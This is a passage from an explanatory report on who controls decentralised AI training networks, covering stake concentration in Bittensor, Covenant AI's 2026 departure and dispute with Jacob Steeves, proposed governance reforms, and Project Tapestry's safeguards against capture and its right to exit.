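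The benefits of a shared network could also go mainly to those who already have the most chips. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a lack of compute and money limits how far open-source developers can compete with large AI companies. If everyone receives the same weights, an organisation with 10,000 chips can run thousands of times as many copies as a volunteer with one. The leading companies would gain little from today's pooled networks, because their own models are better. Organisations with many chips but no frontier model might gain the most.

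### Four kinds of control

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four goals that people confuse: letting more people use AI, develop it, profit from it and govern it. They warn against treating wider access as if it achieved all four. Control over a shared network can be divided in a similar way:

- **Compute:** who supplies the machines and can switch them off
- **Updates:** who decides which contributions enter the network
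- **Rules:** who decides how people join, what they earn and how the rules can change
- **Use:** who can run the network and adapt it

A platform can open one of these and keep another closed:

| Model | Compute | Updates | Rules | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical closed model | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Typical open-weight model | The company | The company | The company | Anyone with suitable hardware |
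| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Covenant AI's validator software | Covenant AI, with rewards through Bittensor | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B, during training | Pluralis and anyone it admitted | Pluralis's averaging machines | Pluralis | Pluralis |
| Tapestry, as planned | Members | Reviewers at the core | A board of major contributors | Members, for their own versions |

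Supplying compute gives a participant little influence if someone else is waiting to take over. Covenant-72B received more updates per round than it used, so a single participant who left in protest would not have slowed the training.

Control over the rules is the most important of the four, because whoever has it can usually change the other three. An organiser can shut out certain machines, change how the validator scores updates, or stop publishing new versions of the weights.

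### When tokens count as votes

Blockchain projects try to avoid a central organiser by giving influence to people who hold the project's digital tokens. Bittensor, the network through which Covenant AI rewarded its participants, is made up of many subnets, each a market that pays for one kind of AI work. Validators score the work, and each validator's scores count in proportion to the tokens that it and its supporters have committed, known as its stake.

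If three validators with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the stake give someone's work scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the ordinary median is 0.8. The stake-weighted median is 0.2, because the first validator has more than half of the stake. The software cuts the higher scores down to 0.2, so the first validator alone decides what the work is worth.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 subnets active up to February 2025 and found that a small share of wallets could dominate much of the network. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together form a majority of the stake. Rewards for the people who did the AI work also correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with the scores for their work (0.1 to 0.3).

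Wallets are an imperfect guide to who has power, because one person can own several, and a validator's wallet may include tokens that supporters can move elsewhere. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. They also found less concentration in larger and older subnets, so some of the inequality may fade as a project grows.

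One proposal is to cap how much stake counts for any one wallet. But a rich holder could get around the cap by splitting tokens among several wallets. Preventing this would require somebody to check who owns the wallets, which would bring back a central authority.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's best-known subnets: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for computing power and Grail for post-training. On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after Covenant-72B brought Bittensor wide attention, founder Sam Dare announced that the company was leaving the network.

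The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) describes Dare's main accusation. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, manage the keys needed to upgrade the network, and Dare said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant AI. Steeves answered these the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

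| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions, the new tokens that fund a subnet | He has no power to do so. He sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affects emissions as any sale does |
| He removed Covenant AI's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability |
| He declared Covenant AI's infrastructure obsolete without consultation | He was not sure what this meant |
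| He used large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were less than 1 per cent of his investment in Dare's teams |

The argument over emissions may be about a single event. Each subnet has its own token, and trading in that token affects the subnet's share of new rewards, so a large investor can reduce a project's funding by selling. Steeves said he had no "privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have" (TAO is Bittensor's main token). That may be true, but few holders own enough of a subnet's tokens to affect its funding noticeably.

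Steeves said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their rewards instead of paying them to participants. If so, an ordinary investor might have sold too.

Bittensor's supporters accused Dare of selling TAO for profit. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that blockchain records show two transfers within hours of the announcement, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* cautioned on 10 April that nobody had independently verified the alleged sale and that Dare had not responded publicly. Morningstar's *IN BRIEF* reports that Astrid Intelligence, an investor in Bittensor, later also said the departing operator had sold much of its holdings.

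A sale would not prove that Dare's complaints were false, since someone who had lost faith in the network would also have reason to sell. But participants and investors who had no part in the dispute lost money. TAO fell from about $338 to a low near $253, and Templar's own token lost almost 63 per cent of its value in a day.

The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, disputed Dare's picture of the relationship. TAO Daily quotes Fish as claiming that Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail, gave them to Dare and helped fund the work. Fish also said Steeves had sold roughly 5 per cent of his holdings. Steeves gave a smaller figure, though the two may have measured the sale against different totals.

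### What Bittensor's own records show

Dare's broader claim has stronger support than the four specific accusations. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Triumvirate's three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network, and "there is no on-chain voting today". *Governance* describes the position in mid-2026, after the dispute. It confirms that a very small group controls upgrades, but not that Steeves controls the group, an accusation he did not address in his reply.

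Bittensor once had a further check. Its documentation from December 2024 describes a Senate of the validators with the most backing, more than half of whom had to approve each proposal. By mid-2026, the developers had removed the Senate's voting system from the software. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) states that control had moved to on-chain voting in February with no central override, but Bittensor's documentation contradicts this.

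Bittensor's developer roadmap says the foundation kept careful control to protect the project while it was young, and planned to hand over power in stages. A small group can repair a serious fault quickly, while thousands of token holders might still be debating it. But the people who benefit from temporary control also decide when it ends.

A week before Covenant AI left, the foundation gave nine collections of code, including the main software that participants use, to a new organisation called Latent 11, according to BlockEden.xyz. The foundation's keys still determine which upgrades take effect on the network. No second team maintains an alternative to the software, whereas at least five independent teams write software for the blockchain Ethereum. Supporters could still call the transfer decentralisation, since the foundation gave something up.

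### Would the reforms help?

Steeves responded to the departure by proposing that people earn control of a subnet by locking up its tokens for months or years. In the original version, as BlockEden.xyz describes it, a person's "conviction" starts at the number of tokens locked and falls steadily to zero by the end of the lock. Every 30 days, whoever has the highest moving average of conviction becomes the subnet's owner.

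Suppose a founding team locks 1,000 tokens for 20 months. After ten months, its conviction has fallen to 500. An investor who then locks 600 tokens for a long period will overtake the team once the moving average catches up. Investors would get early warning if a founder planned to leave, because the founder's lock would be running out. But the investor could take over the project without having written any of its code.

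TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a later version, in which subnets more than a year old can be taken over once conviction reaches 10 per cent, but only if someone with the network's central powers has first switched takeovers on. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the mechanism for building up conviction has since gone live.

A larger reform would limit the Triumvirate's power. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, would let at most 20 approved people propose changes to the network. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree to a change, and a group of up to 32 people would then review it. Half of the group would be chosen for their large stakes and half for owning the most valuable subnets.

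The reviewers could cancel a change if at least 51 per cent of them, or 17 of 32, voted against it. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically within two days. This would be a real check on the three keyholders, but it would be mainly in the hands of wealthy token holders and successful subnet owners. Someone who only supplied computing power would have no vote. The developers had not yet put the system into operation as of the August update.

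### How Tapestry tries to prevent capture

Project Tapestry's organisers planned for this kind of dispute from the start. At the Paris workshop, its chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, said members must not "have things yanked" from them "because somebody changed their business model". According to the AI Alliance's workshop report, he wants the technical design to protect members so that they don't have to rely on promises.

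Each member can send updates to the core for review. It can also adapt the shared base model to its own language, laws or industry, and keep full ownership of this derivative. A member that falls out with the core would therefore still have a working model, unlike a customer cut off from a company's online model.

The AI Alliance's event announcement describes these protections as "enforceable at the protocol level, not dependent on policy or goodwill". That is true of data and models already on a member's computers, which the core cannot reach. But for future improvements, only the consortium's rules would stop the core from rejecting a member's updates or withholding the next base model.

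The power to roll back an update has a similar problem. Suppose a weight is 6 and the best value is 10. One member's update adds 3, and a second member trains on the result and adds the remaining 1. If the core later removes the first update, the weight falls to 7, because the second update only made up the difference left by the first. Rolling back a sabotaged update could damage honest work that was built on it, and the same power would let a hostile core erase a member's influence. A public record of who removed what, and why, would make such abuse easier to spot.

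Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Repo Guide* lists code for a coordinator that combines updates and for a policy that weights contributions to prevent capture. A simple policy would be to cap each member's influence on the average, for example at 25 per cent, even if a member did 60 per cent of the training. This would protect smaller members but make less use of the biggest contributor's work. A large organisation might try to evade the cap by joining several times through subsidiaries, though a consortium that knows its members can prevent this more easily than an anonymous blockchain.

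The AI Alliance plans to give authority over Tapestry to a board of representatives from major contributing organisations. The board would be harder for one person to capture than Bittensor's three keys, provided the representatives were independent of each other. But if "major" means having the most chips and money, smaller members could have as little say as they have now.

Tapestry will also depend at first on decisions made outside the project, because it plans to start from an existing open-weight model and move to its own base model when it has enough compute and data. The company that built that first model will already have made many of the choices that LeCun wants to open up.

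### Can participants copy the network and leave?

The AI Alliance promises users of Tapestry a "right to exit". Open-source software offers the same protection through forks, in which developers copy a program's code and continue it as a separate project. SoftwareSeni's *Open Source Governance Models* gives two examples. The company HashiCorp controlled Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, and a dispute over Terraform's licensing led to a fork called OpenTofu. A similar dispute over the database Redis led to a fork called Valkey. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now hosts both forks.

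Copying a neural network is just as simple. At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B is 144 gigabytes, which a home connection of 60 megabits per second can download in a little over five hours. Improving it is much harder, because further training requires many powerful machines, while a programmer can fix a software bug on a laptop.

Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 participants leave with a complete copy of the network, and all participants have equal hardware. The two projects start out equally good, but the 900 who stayed can do nine times as much training, so the departing group may soon have the worse network. The departing group also loses access to data that other members kept on their own computers.

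Developers of a software fork can often copy useful changes from the original program while the two remain similar. Copying updates between two separately trained networks would probably get harder as their weights drift apart, since an update designed for one might interfere with what the other has learned. Separate modules would help, but each module still relies on the base model it was trained with. Tapestry's work groups have yet to solve the related problem of how members can keep their local adaptations when the shared base changes.

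The Covenant dispute shows that a copy of a network may be of little use without the organisation behind it. Anyone could keep using Covenant-72B after Covenant AI left. But Teutonic, which replaced Templar, started again with a much smaller network instead of continuing to train the 72-billion-parameter one, possibly because it used a different training method.

The threat of leaving also protects large participants more than small ones. If a national research institute with unusual data and thousands of chips threatens to quit Tapestry, the core has good reason to negotiate. A volunteer with one graphics card would have to persuade many others to leave too to have similar leverage. The right to copy can therefore prevent one organiser from dominating but still leave most influence with a few major contributors.

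For now, alternatives outside the platforms protect participants better than the platforms themselves do, because anyone unhappy with a pooled network can download a stronger open-weight model from a company. That option would disappear if the shared network became the best one available, or if companies stopped releasing their weights. Participants would then depend more on the platform and find it harder to leave.

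If a network's weights can't be extracted, nobody can copy it, which Long considers necessary for participants to earn money from it. Long and colleagues note that such a project could still publish its design, settings and training data, but a group that left would have to train a replacement.

Paying participants thus conflicts with letting them leave with what they helped to build. Participants in an unextractable network would be like a company's shareholders, who can sell their shares but cannot take the factory with them. Before contributing much, they would need voting rights that the operator could not remove. Bittensor promised a gradual move to community ownership in its December 2024 documentation, but three foundation keys still controlled every upgrade in mid-2026.
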